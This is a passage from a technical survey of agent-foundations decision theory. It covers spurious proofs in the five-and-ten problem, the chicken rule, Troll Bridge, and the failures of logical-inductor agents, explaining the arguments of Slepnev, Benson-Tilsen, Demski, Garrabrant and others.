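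Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly how search order matters for one kind of agent. The derivation for an agent without a default twice uses a step of the form "there is a proof, so the agent will find it". The agent can take these steps only if it knows enough about its own search, such as that if there is a proof that taking the ten leads to $0, it will find that proof before any proof that taking the ten leads to something else. These steps can't always be available, because the agent could then use the same argument to prove that it takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

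To study this, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent an oracle that can determine whether PA proves any given statement, so the agent finds every proof that exists. For each action in turn, the agent goes through a list of possible utilities in order, checking whether PA proves that the action leads to that utility. It stores the first utility for which PA proves this. After checking every action, it takes the one with the highest stored utility, using a fixed rule to break ties.

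For each action, the agent stores either the true utility or the first utility on that action's list. If PA proves that an action leads to a wrong utility, such as that taking the ten leads to $0, then PA also proves that the agent doesn't take that action. PA then proves every statement about what the action leads to, so the agent stops at the first one. Benson-Tilsen uses this to derive a rule for predicting the agent's choice from the true utilities and the first entries on the lists.

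Applied to the two bills, with possible utilities of $0, $5 and $10 and ties going to the ten, the rule gives these results:

| First value tried for the five | Tries $0 first for the ten | Tries $5 first for the ten | Tries $10 first for the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | takes $10 | takes $10 | takes $10 |
| $5 | takes $5 | takes $10 | takes $10 |
| $10 | takes $5 | takes $10 | takes $10 |

Suppose the agent tries $5 first for the five and $0 first for the ten. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the ten, the agent would store $0 for the ten and $5 for the five. It would then take the five and not the ten. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, so the agent takes the five.

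The top left result is correct for the wrong reason. When the agent tries $0 first for both bills, a proof that it doesn't take the five would lead it to store $0 for the five. It would then take the ten, which it chooses even in a tie. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and the agent rejects the five because it has proved that taking the five leads to $0.

Most of the table looks reassuring, but it depends on how ties are broken. An agent that tries $5 first for both bills takes the ten, but if ties went to the five, it would take the five. A designer who doesn't know which action is better can't set up the lists and the tie-breaking rule to suit. Benson-Tilsen concludes that only one strategy guarantees the best result whatever the actions turn out to be worth: for every action, start with a value at least as high as any possible utility. (The proof assumes that there is always some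 larger payoff for the agent to miss. When the only possibilities are $0, $5 and $10, at least one other order also works.)

Starting with the highest value is safe. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent would store an enormous value for that action and then take it, which would make the proof wrong. PA is sound, so it has no such proof. This has much the same effect as the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action that it proves it won't take. Slepnev's 2010 agent had some of this protection because it took the action with the largest utility it could find. If it had enough time to prove that it wouldn't take the ten and that the ten therefore led to a million dollars, it would have taken the ten. Agents that stop after finding one value for each action don't have this protection.

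### A proof from someone else

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) describes an agent that checks a proof supplied by another program instead of searching for one itself. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides by some other method, which can be as good as you like. In Slepnev's example, action 1 pays 5 and any other action pays 10.

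At first the agent seems easy to protect. A proof that it should take action 1 has to mention what the agent does when it receives that very proof, and a proof can't be long enough to contain itself. Slepnev gets round this by having the proof refer to the program that produces it. Call this program Q, and let X be the statement:

"If the agent takes action 1 when given Q's output, it gets 5. If it does anything else, it gets at most 5."

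Q searches all possible proofs until it finds one of X, then gives it to the agent. If X is provable, Q finds a proof and the agent accepts it and takes action 1, so X is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. The agent therefore gets a valid proof that action 1 is best, takes that action, and receives 5 instead of 10.

Slepnev's construction resolves two of the earlier worries. Q has no time limit, so the ordinary form of Löb's theorem is enough. The agent's default isn't suspicious either, because the agent never reaches it. A program like Q could use the same method to make the agent take any action.

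Checking proofs for validity therefore isn't enough to protect an agent from whoever supplies them. The agent might avoid this problem by doing its own searching or accepting proofs only from a source it trusts, but Slepnev was more worried that someone might build a search like Q's by accident.

### Complicated worlds

Suppose Slepnev's world performs a very long calculation before it pays out the 10. An honest proof that action 2 is better now has to account for the calculation, and could be extremely long. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length. It has to show that action 1 pays 5, which takes one line of the world's program. It also has to show that the agent takes action 1, which depends on the agent and the search. The rest of the world's program doesn't matter. If the honest proof takes a million lines and the spurious one takes ten thousand, an agent that can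 read only a hundred thousand lines will never find the honest one.

The designer of such an agent might reasonably program it to start with the actions that are likely to have short proofs. The agent would then consider action 1 first and could find the spurious proof before it considered action 2. PA can prove this from the agent's code, which puts action 1 first.

Demski and Garrabrant claim more generally that if we replace a simple universe with one that behaves in the same way but is harder to predict, the shortest proof will be spurious. This is less certain, because they don't give a derivation for an agent that looks at all the proofs in order of length, and the doubt about what such an agent can prove applies here. PA would have to prove that no proof in favour of the $10 comes before the spurious one. Checking every shorter proof would establish this, but a proof that recorded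 all those checks would be far too long. Slepnev's agent doesn't need this step, so his example is stronger evidence that complicated worlds are dangerous.

Slepnev also considers a case in which the long calculation ends with the world paying 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is then the better choice, but the agent may take it because of the same spurious proof, without finding out what action 2 pays.

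## Does it help if the agent does whatever it proves it will not do?

A spurious proof that taking the ten leads to $0 can exist only because the agent doesn't take the ten. One way to block such proofs is to have the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the early online discussions, worked out this rule in April 2011 and phrased it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Theorists now call it the chicken rule.

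Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gave the rule to an agent that has the code of its world and can ask an oracle whether PA proves any given statement. The agent works in three steps:

1. For each action a, ask whether PA proves "A() is not a". If it does, return a at once.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
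3. Return the action with the highest u.

Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

### One payoff for each bill

The agent never takes an action at step 1. Suppose PA proved that the agent doesn't take the ten. The oracle would report the proof, the agent would take the ten, and PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so there is no such proof. (If PA proved the same thing about both bills, the agent would take whichever it checked first, and one of the conclusions would still be false.) Although the agent never acts at step 1, having that step in its code limits what PA can prove about it.

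Slepnev first wrote that such a proof would make the formal system inconsistent, and a reader corrected this to "unsound". A system that proves "A() is not 10" when A() is 10 is unsound, because it has proved something false, but it is inconsistent only if it also proves "A() is 10". For the first action on the agent's list, PA would be inconsistent, because it could verify the proof and then deduce from the agent's code that the agent takes that action. For later actions, the argument has to assume that PA is sound.

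Now consider the payoffs. The universe's code gives PA short proofs that taking the five leads to $5 and taking the ten leads to $10. These proofs don't depend on how the agent makes its choice. Suppose PA also had a spurious proof that taking the ten leads to $0. It would then follow that:

1. If A() = 10, then U() = 10.
2. If A() = 10, then U() = 0.
3. U() has only one value, so A() is not 10.

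But PA can't prove this, as we have just seen. So PA proves only the correct payoff for each bill. The agent finds $5 for the five and $10 for the ten, whatever order it searches in, and takes the ten. Slepnev gives the same argument for Newcomb's problem, where his agent takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000.

The rule also breaks the derivation that led the earlier agent to take the five. That derivation supposed that PA proves P, the statement that taking the five leads to $5 and taking the ten leads to $0. The agent then took the five, which made P true. Now suppose the agent has the chicken rule and checks the ten first. If PA proves P, it also proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, so the agent takes the ten and gets $10, which makes P false. We can no longer show that if P is provable, it is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

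### Why the agent can't predict itself

When an ordinary program halts, PA can prove what it returns. Slepnev's agent returns 10, as we have just proved, so it may seem odd that PA can't prove this.

The difference is that the agent gets past step 1 only if an oracle reports that certain proofs don't exist, and PA can't prove that those reports are true. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if PA could prove that it doesn't prove some statement, it could also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it can't, so it can't prove that the agent gets past step 1. Our own argument assumed that PA is sound, which PA can't prove.

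The agent can therefore be certain of every theorem of PA without being certain of its own action. Its world is still deterministic and contains the agent, but, as Slepnev puts it, "determinism is just out of the formal system's reach". This works only because the agent's certainty is limited to PA's theorems. An agent that was certain of every truth of arithmetic, including the oracle's answers, couldn't follow the rule, because it would have to do something it was certain it wouldn't do.

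Slepnev's agent is optimal in a limited sense. If PA proves what each action leads to, the agent takes the action with the best payoff. If some action has no provable payoff, the agent gives up. A reader suggested valuing such actions at zero instead. Slepnev agreed this would work but didn't want to call the result optimal. He said these cases often arise in asymmetric games, and he had no good solution for those.

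The rule allows some cooperation. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012) describes similar agents as formulas, so that their actions can be stated in PA without mentioning an oracle. Two agents with the same formula cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. The rule prevents each agent from proving that it will cooperate, but each can still prove that if it cooperates, so does the other.

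### Doing without the oracle

No real program has an oracle, so Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) describes a version with a limited search. Suppose the honest proofs about the two bills have at most L symbols. The agent first looks through all proofs of up to M symbols, where M is a little more than 2L. If it finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action. Otherwise it looks for proofs about payoffs, starting with the shortest.

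Suppose there were a spurious proof of at most L symbols that the ten leads to $0. Combining it with the honest proof would give a proof, only slightly longer than 2L symbols, that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent would find this proof in the first search and take the ten, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore reaches the honest proofs before any spurious ones. Since this agent is an ordinary program, PA does prove which bill it takes, but every such proof has more than M symbols, and the agent acts before it searches proofs that long.

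But the designer has to know L in advance. This is easy when the choice is between two bills, but if the world performs a very long calculation before it pays out, the legitimate proofs could be enormous. Slepnev had complained that an earlier agent's search limit was a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the world's program.

One of Nesov's readers pointed out that M is part of the agent's code, so increasing it could make the honest proofs longer, which would increase L and require a still larger M. Nesov agreed that this could happen, although it doesn't in his example, where the proofs use only the world's code. For some agents, there might be no M large enough.

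### Does an agent with an oracle need the rule?

Only some agents with an oracle for provability can do without the chicken rule, although participants in later discussions said that such agents can. The agents that Benson-Tilsen studied have an oracle and no chicken rule, and some of them take the five. One example is an agent that tries $5 first for the five and $0 first for the ten.

A particular order of search can replace the rule. Suppose the agent goes through the possible utilities from highest to lowest. For each utility, it checks every action in turn and takes the first one that PA proves will lead to that utility. Suppose also that PA proves the true payoff of every action, and that the best payoff is $10.

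PA is sound, so it cannot prove that any action leads to more than $10. If it could, the agent would take that action and get at most $10, making the proved statement false. The agent therefore finds no proof until it gets down to $10. There it finds a proof for at least one action, and the action it takes pays $10 because PA is sound.

So the claim holds if PA is sound, there is a highest utility to start from, and PA can prove what each action actually leads to. Even then, the order of search ensures only that the agent chooses correctly. Suppose the agent first asks whether taking the ten leads to $10, the oracle answers yes, and the agent takes the ten. PA can check the proof behind a "yes", so it proves that the agent takes the ten, and therefore also that taking the five leads to $0, to $10 and to anything else. This doesn't affect the agent, which has already stopped, but it means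 that nobody can use PA to find out what the five would have been worth to this agent. With the chicken rule they could, because PA proves only that the five leads to $5.

An agent that uses conditional probabilities has another reason to want the rule, because conditioning on an action with probability zero gives 0/0, whatever order the agent searches in. For this agent, the rule is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in Paul Christiano and colleagues' framework for probabilities over arithmetic, the rule may only give the rejected action an infinitesimal probability. The agent could then calculate a value for the action, but without any guarantee that the value would be right.

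### Supposing that one's logic has failed

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also says it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. These worries are reasonable but not decisive. The agent gives up a prediction it didn't need, and a logically omniscient agent may have no alternative, since Benson-Tilsen shows that only a search with much the same effect guarantees the best outcome.

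A commenter on Slepnev's post raises a different criticism. The commenter had hoped the rule would give a general way to work out what an agent's other actions would lead to, but then noticed that an easier method does the same thing. If you replaced the agent with an equivalent program that PA can't understand, PA could no longer rule out any of its actions. However, you would first have to find every copy of the agent in the world, and the difficult part was already knowing how the world depends on the agent.

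A more serious problem is that when the agent considers an action it won't take, it has to suppose that its own logic has proved something false. PA can't prove that Slepnev's agent doesn't take the five, but it can prove that the agent takes the five only if PA proves that it doesn't. The agent could take the five because of the chicken rule, or because it had found a wrong payoff for one of the bills, and a wrong payoff would trigger the rule. Either way, PA would have proved that the agent doesn't take the five when in fact it does.

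This does no harm if the bills always pay their face value. But suppose that taking the ten pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. A program that just takes the ten gets $10. Slepnev's agent takes the five, because it can prove that the ten leads to $0:

1. Suppose PA proves that taking the ten leads to $0, and suppose the agent takes the ten anyway.
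2. If it did so because of the chicken rule, PA proves that it doesn't take the ten.
3. If it did so because it found a proof that the ten pays $10, PA proves two payoffs for the ten, and so again proves that the agent doesn't take it. (A wrong payoff for the five would have triggered the rule already.)
4. In both cases, the ten pays nothing.

This shows that if PA proves the ten leads to $0, then the ten does lead to $0. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

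### The troll under the bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* is a better-known problem of this kind, and presents a result by Sam Eisenstat as a story. An agent wants to get to the other side of a river. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the first version, this means that the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

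| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
| Agent doesn't cross | 0 | 0 |

Almost everyone who has studied PA believes it is consistent, so crossing should be worth 10. The agent reasons in PA and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, which protects it from the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. It can easily prove that staying is worth 0, so it crosses only if it can prove that crossing is worth 10.

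Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument can be carried out in PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves Q, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing leads to +10.
3. So PA proves that crossing leads both to −10 and to +10, and therefore proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA can also verify the proof that the agent found, and deduce from the agent's code that it crosses.
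5. PA therefore proves a contradiction. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves Q, then Q is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q. If PA also proved that crossing leads to +10, it would be inconsistent, by steps 3 and 4. So if PA is consistent, the agent finds only the proof of Q and stays put.

Demski's own version of the argument applies Löb's theorem while supposing that the agent crosses. A reader pointed out that this isn't generally valid. The order of steps above avoids the problem because it drops both suppositions before applying the theorem. Readers also supplied step 4, which Demski had left out.

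This agent's mistake, if it is one, differs from the mistake in the five-and-ten problem. There, PA proved that the agent doesn't take the ten, and could therefore prove any payoff for taking it. In the bridge problem, PA can't prove that the agent doesn't cross, because that would require proving that PA is consistent. It proves exactly one payoff for crossing, which is what the chicken rule was meant to achieve, but it isn't the payoff we expected. In the five-and-ten problem, a spurious proof always contradicted a legitimate one. But there is no legitimate proof that crossing the bridge leads to +10, because it would also have to show that PA is consistent.

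*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a version of Eisenstat's example without a troll. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that doing so leads to 10, and it gets 5. The result also holds without an oracle. If the agent searches only proofs of up to n symbols, the argument against action 1 still works, and its length grows only with the number of digits in n.

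### An agent that can take risks

The first version of Troll Bridge might show only that an agent shouldn't insist on proof. A more sensible agent would estimate the chance that something is wrong with its logic and cross if the risk is small enough. Demski therefore describes a second version, in which the agent has probabilities and gives probability zero to everything that PA disproves. It decides like this:

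- If crossing has probability zero, cross.
- If not crossing has probability zero, don't cross.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and don't cross if they are equal.

The first two lines are the chicken rule for probabilities. If the agent crosses because of the first line, the troll now blows up the bridge.

Let p be the agent's probability that it would be crossing for this reason. If it could weigh the risk in the ordinary way, crossing would be worth 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p, which is positive when p is less than one half. But the agent can go through nearly the same argument as before. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10. The agent is then certain of this, so it gives crossing an expected utility of −10. If it crosses, it must be because of the first line, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that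 crossing leads to −10, and the agent doesn't cross.

The agent's estimate of the risk has no effect on this. Demski notes that the agent would stay put even if the loss from the explosion were as small as 0.000001. A merely cautious agent would give up a chance to gain 10 to avoid such a small loss only if it thought an explosion was almost certain. This agent is completely certain, and its certainty comes from a proof that works only because the agent accepts it.

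One reader objected that the argument depends heavily on the agent's code. If the first agent crossed by default when it had no proof either way, the proof would fail. Demski replied that we can adapt the troll to the agent. For example, if the second agent crosses when the two expected utilities are equal, the troll can treat a tie as another dumb reason, and the proof works again. This is a good defence of the example as a test of the rule, since a designer wouldn't want an agent's good sense to depend on how it breaks ties. However, different designs may need different trolls.

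Demski extends the argument to agents that play repeatedly and sometimes cross at random to see what happens. The troll counts crossing at random as another dumb reason and blows up the bridge. Demski says that even an agent using a logical inductor, a process that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, eventually stops crossing. It might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, until it finds the proof. He leaves out the derivation for this case. When a reader questioned whether the argument works for agents that aren't logically omniscient, Demski replied that it needs a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches and some assumptions about the search.

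A simpler learner that tracks only its rewards, and doesn't reason about proofs, can do better. If it expects the bridge to be safe, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. It may never learn to cross if it starts out pessimistic, since the troll punishes its random attempts. The agents that reason about themselves, however, end up refusing to cross whatever they believed at first.

### Is staying put a mistake?

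Demski objects to the first agent's reason for staying put, but not to the decision itself, since the agent crosses only if it has a guarantee and none is available. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also seems to treat the consistency of arithmetic as depending on whether it crosses.

One reader thought that the agent's reasoning was sane if put differently. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved that PA is consistent. But PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the bridge would blow up and I had better not cross. This is a strong defence of the first agent because it uses Gödel's theorem to explain why crossing would be a sign of trouble, without assuming that crossing is bad.

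Another reader distinguished between the agent and someone watching it. If you know the agent's code and see it step onto the bridge, you should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding what to do, and should consider only what crossing would cause. The post that gives the example without a troll similarly calls the proof "causally backwards", because it reasons from the agent's action back to the proof search that must have caused it. When we ask what an intervention would cause, we cut the link between an action and its causes, which rules out this backward reasoning.

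It isn't obvious how to cut such a link in arithmetic. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* points out that it makes no sense to say that one sentence about the natural numbers causes another to be true, and proposes a logical counterpart of causation instead.

Demski compares the problem with the smoking lesion, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. In both cases, a fault inside the agent makes an action more likely and also causes harm, and an agent that treats its actions as evidence avoids that action. He has defended evidential decision theory against such objections, but says his defences don't work for the troll problem. An agent that knows how it makes decisions can reply that statistics about other smokers don't apply to it. It can't dismiss the link between crossing and faulty logic in this way, because that link is a theorem about its own code.

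He also gives a chess example in which you see that you could put your queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. You reason that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so you decide against it. When a reader pressed him, Demski conceded that it can be sensible to expect more bad moves after one that looks bad. He still rejects circular reasoning, in which the move looks bad only because you expect to play badly after it, and you expect to play badly only because you made the move.

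He admits that the first agent may not be guilty of this, but thinks the second one is. The second agent could cross as a calculated risk, so it has no independent reason to think that crossing would be dumb. A defender can answer that the agent's conclusion is true, because an agent with this code crosses only if something has gone wrong. But then the fault is in the design, because if PA is consistent, a program that crosses without thinking gets 10 from either troll, and a designer who compared the programs would prefer that one.

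Some supporters of the proof-searching agent told Demski that the problem is unfair. They think the agent is perfectly reasonable to believe that its action controls whether PA is consistent. Demski agrees that the case against the agent depends almost entirely on whether this belief is unreasonable.

He doesn't conclude that designers should simply drop the chicken rule, because their agents would then be vulnerable to ordinary spurious proofs, which he considers much more common. Designers who dropped it would need a completely different way to reject those proofs. Otherwise, he suggests, they could accept that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will remain vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

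## Does giving up logical omniscience remove the problem?

Mathematicians often give odds on statements they haven't proved. By the prime number theorem, about one in 230 of the numbers near 10^100 is prime. A coherent agent would assign probability 0 or 1 from the start to the claim that a particular one of these numbers is prime, but a person with no time to test it might start with 1/230. If the number ends in 7, it isn't divisible by 2 or 5, and the person's probability rises to about 1/92.

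An agent could think about its own program in the same way. Before it has worked out which bill it takes, it might assign a probability of one half to taking each one, so it doesn't have to divide by zero. Whether this helps depends on where the probabilities come from and on what the agent comes to believe about a bill it never takes.

### Coherent as far as one knows

In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a "slightly more realistic" theory of personal probability. It replaces logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows, so people need to be certain only of the logical truths they have recognised. Someone can even know p, and know that p implies q, without having inferred q. A bookmaker who knows more logic can still win money from such a person, but so can one who already knows who won the race, and nobody calls the bettor irrational for that.

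Daniel Garber took up logical omniscience in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) because of Clark Glymour's puzzle about scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for over half a century. If e is the old evidence and h the new theory, then P(e) = 1, so P(h|e) = P(h), and e can't make h any more probable. Garber's explanation is that Einstein instead learned that h entails e. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known this as soon as he thought of h.

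To let an agent learn such things, Garber treats "h entails e" as a single sentence with no internal structure, so that coherence doesn't fix its probability. He adds one requirement:

P(h and e and "h entails e") = P(h and "h entails e").

An agent that is sure of h and sure that h entails e must also be sure of e. Garber proves that coherent probabilities can meet this requirement and still give almost every sentence of the form "h entails e" a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a scientist gives h probability 0.2, "h entails e" probability 0.3, and both being true probability 0.12. When the scientist discovers the entailment, the probability of h rises to 0.12/0.3 = 0.4. Garber thinks that logical and empirical ignorance should be treated alike, and that this approach does so. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing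 how many books the Library of Congress holds.

In 2004, the logician Haim Gaifman explicitly modeled the agent's limited resources. His agent considers only a finite set of sentences at any time, and its probabilities have to respect only the proofs it can write using those sentences. With more resources, it can consider more sentences and write more proofs, so some of its probabilities have to change.

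On all these accounts, an agent that hasn't worked out what its program returns can give "A() = 10" a positive probability. But the accounts put few limits on what the agent may expect from taking the ten. Until it has noticed a proof to the contrary, it can be fifty-fifty about which bill it takes and still be sure that taking the ten leads to $0. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar complaint about Hacking's approach, which relaxes the rules until someone has proved an implication but doesn't explain what the probabilities should be before then.

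### A market in mathematical statements

Their own proposal, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the share costs 30 cents today, today's probability is 0.3, and anyone can buy or sell at that price. The definition has four parts:

1. A deductive process is a program that slowly publishes theorems, a finite number each day.
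2. A market is a sequence of prices. On each day n, it gives every sentence of a formal language, such as that of PA, a price between 0 and 1.
3. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling, which can respond to the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains have no limit. To find these gains and losses, we value its cash and shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent, by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems published so far.

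A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. This requirement is weaker than the one behind the Dutch book argument, which is that nobody should be able to make a guaranteed profit. A bookmaker who has calculated one distant digit of pi can still profit from a logical inductor, but no efficient strategy can keep profiting forever without risking more and more money.

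Suppose the market price of a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" were 50 cents every day. A trader could sell these shares, staking a small part of its money each time. It would win 50 cents on about nine shares in ten and lose 50 cents on the others, so its wealth would grow without limit. The price therefore can't stay at 50 cents. At 10 cents, the trader can profit only by predicting which digits are 7s. If no efficient program can do that, the price settles near 10 cents.

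Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute a logical inductor. Roughly, their algorithm goes through a list of possible traders, adding more each day, and combines their trades into those of one "supertrader". It then looks for prices at which the supertrader wouldn't trade.

### Certain in the limit, and confident well before

Suppose φ entails ψ, but a share in φ costs 60 cents and a share in ψ costs 40. Once the deductive process has published the implication, a trader can sell φ, buy ψ and keep the 20 cents. It can't lose, because if it has to pay out on φ, then ψ is also true and pays the same amount. If the gap never closed, the trader could repeat this every day and make unlimited profits. So gaps like this shrink to zero, and in the limit the prices are coherent.

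A logical inductor therefore approaches logical omniscience but doesn't reach it on any particular day. An agent that uses one has to act on some day, so one might hope that the agent will still be unsure of its own action.

But a logical inductor can be nearly certain of a statement long before anyone proves it. If an efficient program can write out a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if the proofs are too long to find by then. Suppose an agent faces the two bills every day and always takes the five. If the price of "the agent takes the five today" stayed well below $1, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying it every day, so the price approaches $1. The agent therefore becomes almost certain of its choice before making it, without finding a proof or simulating itself.

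Statements about the market's own prices don't cause a contradiction either. The price of a sentence that amounts to "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" approaches 50 cents. This matters because if an agent acts on the prices, "the agent takes the ten" is also a statement about prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that most of these guarantees hold only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes. They also say that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about, and that it is unclear how well it answers questions about impossible situations.

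### The trader who never has to pay

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, gives the five-and-ten problem to an agent that does use a logical inductor to make decisions. On day n it takes bill A_n and gets utility U_n, where

U_n = A_n / 10.

The five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. If E_n stands for the expected value according to that day's prices, the agent's rule is:

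- take the five if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10)
- otherwise, take the ten.

Garrabrant shows that there is a logical inductor with which the agent settles permanently on the five, rather than learning to take the ten as one would hope.

His construction uses conditional contracts, which are bets that become void if some condition fails. Suppose a contract costs 2 cents and pays $1 if the agent takes the ten and gets utility 1. If the agent takes the ten and gets utility 0, the contract pays nothing. If the agent takes the five, the contract is void and the buyer gets the 2 cents back.

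A trader can put this contract together from ordinary shares. To sell one, it sells a share in "the agent takes the ten and gets utility 1" and buys 0.02 of a share in "the agent takes the ten". The seller ends up with:

| What happens | From the share it sold | From the 0.02 share it bought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the ten, gets utility 1 | −$1.00 | +$0.02 | −$0.98 |
| Takes the ten, gets utility 0 | $0 | +$0.02 | +$0.02 |
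| Takes the five | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The two trades cancel out at the start if the first share costs 2 per cent as much as a whole share in "the agent takes the ten". The ratio formula then gives a conditional probability of 0.02 for getting utility 1. So a trader that holds the contract's price at 2 cents keeps down the utility the agent expects from taking the ten.

Suppose that one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day it sells as many of these contracts as anyone wants at 2 cents, so the agent values the ten at about 0.02. The trader also keeps the five at its correct value of 0.5. The agent therefore takes the five. The contracts on the ten are then void, and those on the five pay exactly what they cost, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

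A market normally corrects a bad opinion by taking money from the traders who hold it. But here a trader that realises the ten is worth 1 can only buy contracts at 2 cents and then get its money back, so it makes no profit from being right. To raise the price, it would have to outspend the rich trader, and it will never have enough money to do that.

A logical inductor can have such prices even though "if the agent takes the ten, it gets utility 1" follows from the definition of U_n. As a material conditional, this statement does get a price close to $1. But the price of "the agent takes the ten" goes to zero at the same time, so the conditional probability is a ratio of two tiny numbers, and a small error in the prices can cause a huge error in the ratio.

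For example, suppose that a share in "the agent takes the ten" costs 1/(n + 1)² dollars on day n, which is 25 cents on the first day, 11 cents on the second and a hundredth of a cent on day 99. Suppose also that 98 per cent of the price is for the case where the agent takes the ten and gets nothing. On day 99, the material conditional has a probability of more than 99.99 per cent, but the conditional probability that the ten is worth 1 is still 2 per cent. A trader can make money by selling shares in the ten, because the agent never takes it. But if each day's shares pay out before the next day, a trader that stakes all its money this way every day will never more than double it, and the definition of a logical inductor rules out only unlimited gains.

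Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process establishes A_n and U_n in time for the next day's trading. If the process takes longer, the rich trader's money is tied up in the meantime, so the trader can repeat the trick only on some days.

One reader asked whether a trader with most of the money is a fair example of what goes wrong. Sam Eisenstat, whose result Troll Bridge is based on, replied that researchers often have to consider the worst case because it is hard to say exactly how a logical inductor will behave. He expected such problems to correspond to real ones, but called that a difficult question. Garrabrant's argument shows that a logical inductor can lead the agent to take the five, though not that every logical inductor does.

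### When the agent can prove what the ten pays

Eisenstat also had a way to deal with Garrabrant's example. Suppose each day's prices obey the laws of probability as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned, a condition called propositional consistency, and suppose they give probability 1 to everything the deductive process has already proved. There is a very short proof that if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1. Once it is available, "the agent takes the ten and gets less than 1" costs exactly nothing. "The agent takes the ten" and "the agent takes the ten and gets 1" must then have the same price, so their ratio is 1, however low the price is. The rich trader can't change this, and the agent takes the ten. (If the price were exactly zero, the ratio would be 0/0 again, so the agent may still need something to keep the price above zero.)

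As Eisenstat says, though, the reason for using a logical inductor is to handle problems in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to in the time it has, and must generalise from experience. The five-and-ten problem is only an illustration. Suppose the ten pays out only if a long calculation returns 1, and such calculations return 1 in 99 per cent of cases. The following prices obey the laws of probability:

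- "The calculation returns 1" costs 99 cents.
- "The agent takes the ten" costs a tenth of a cent.
- "The agent takes the ten and the calculation returns 1" costs a thousandth of a cent.

The agent is 99 per cent sure that the calculation returns 1, but only 1 per cent sure of this given that it takes the ten, so it takes the five. The deductive process later publishes the result, which is 1, but every contract conditional on taking the ten is already void. The agent never sees a result from a day on which it took the ten, so the rich trader can keep betting that those days would be different. Eisenstat thought this difficulty would need new ideas.

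Another reader concluded that the approximation must be at fault, because an agent with an oracle for provability takes the ten even without the chicken rule. That is true only if the agent looks for payoffs in a suitable order.

One could also train the market on counterfactuals directly. Benson-Tilsen describes such a scheme as a natural baseline, but admits that it also "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals". Its guarantee applies to the actions the agent takes. The agent could instead stop using conditional expectations and form separate opinions about what each action would cause. However, according to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. This is a reason to keep the two equal, but it doesn't determine what they should be for an action the agent never takes, because bets on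 that action never pay out.

### Ignorance the agent can't return to

Garrabrant describes another obstacle, which the ten's true value doesn't remove. The agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1. A predictor is otherwise far more powerful than the agent, but it doesn't know the bit and assigns each value a probability of 1/2. If the bit is 1, the agent gets its bill plus a bonus of $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would take the five if the bit were 0.

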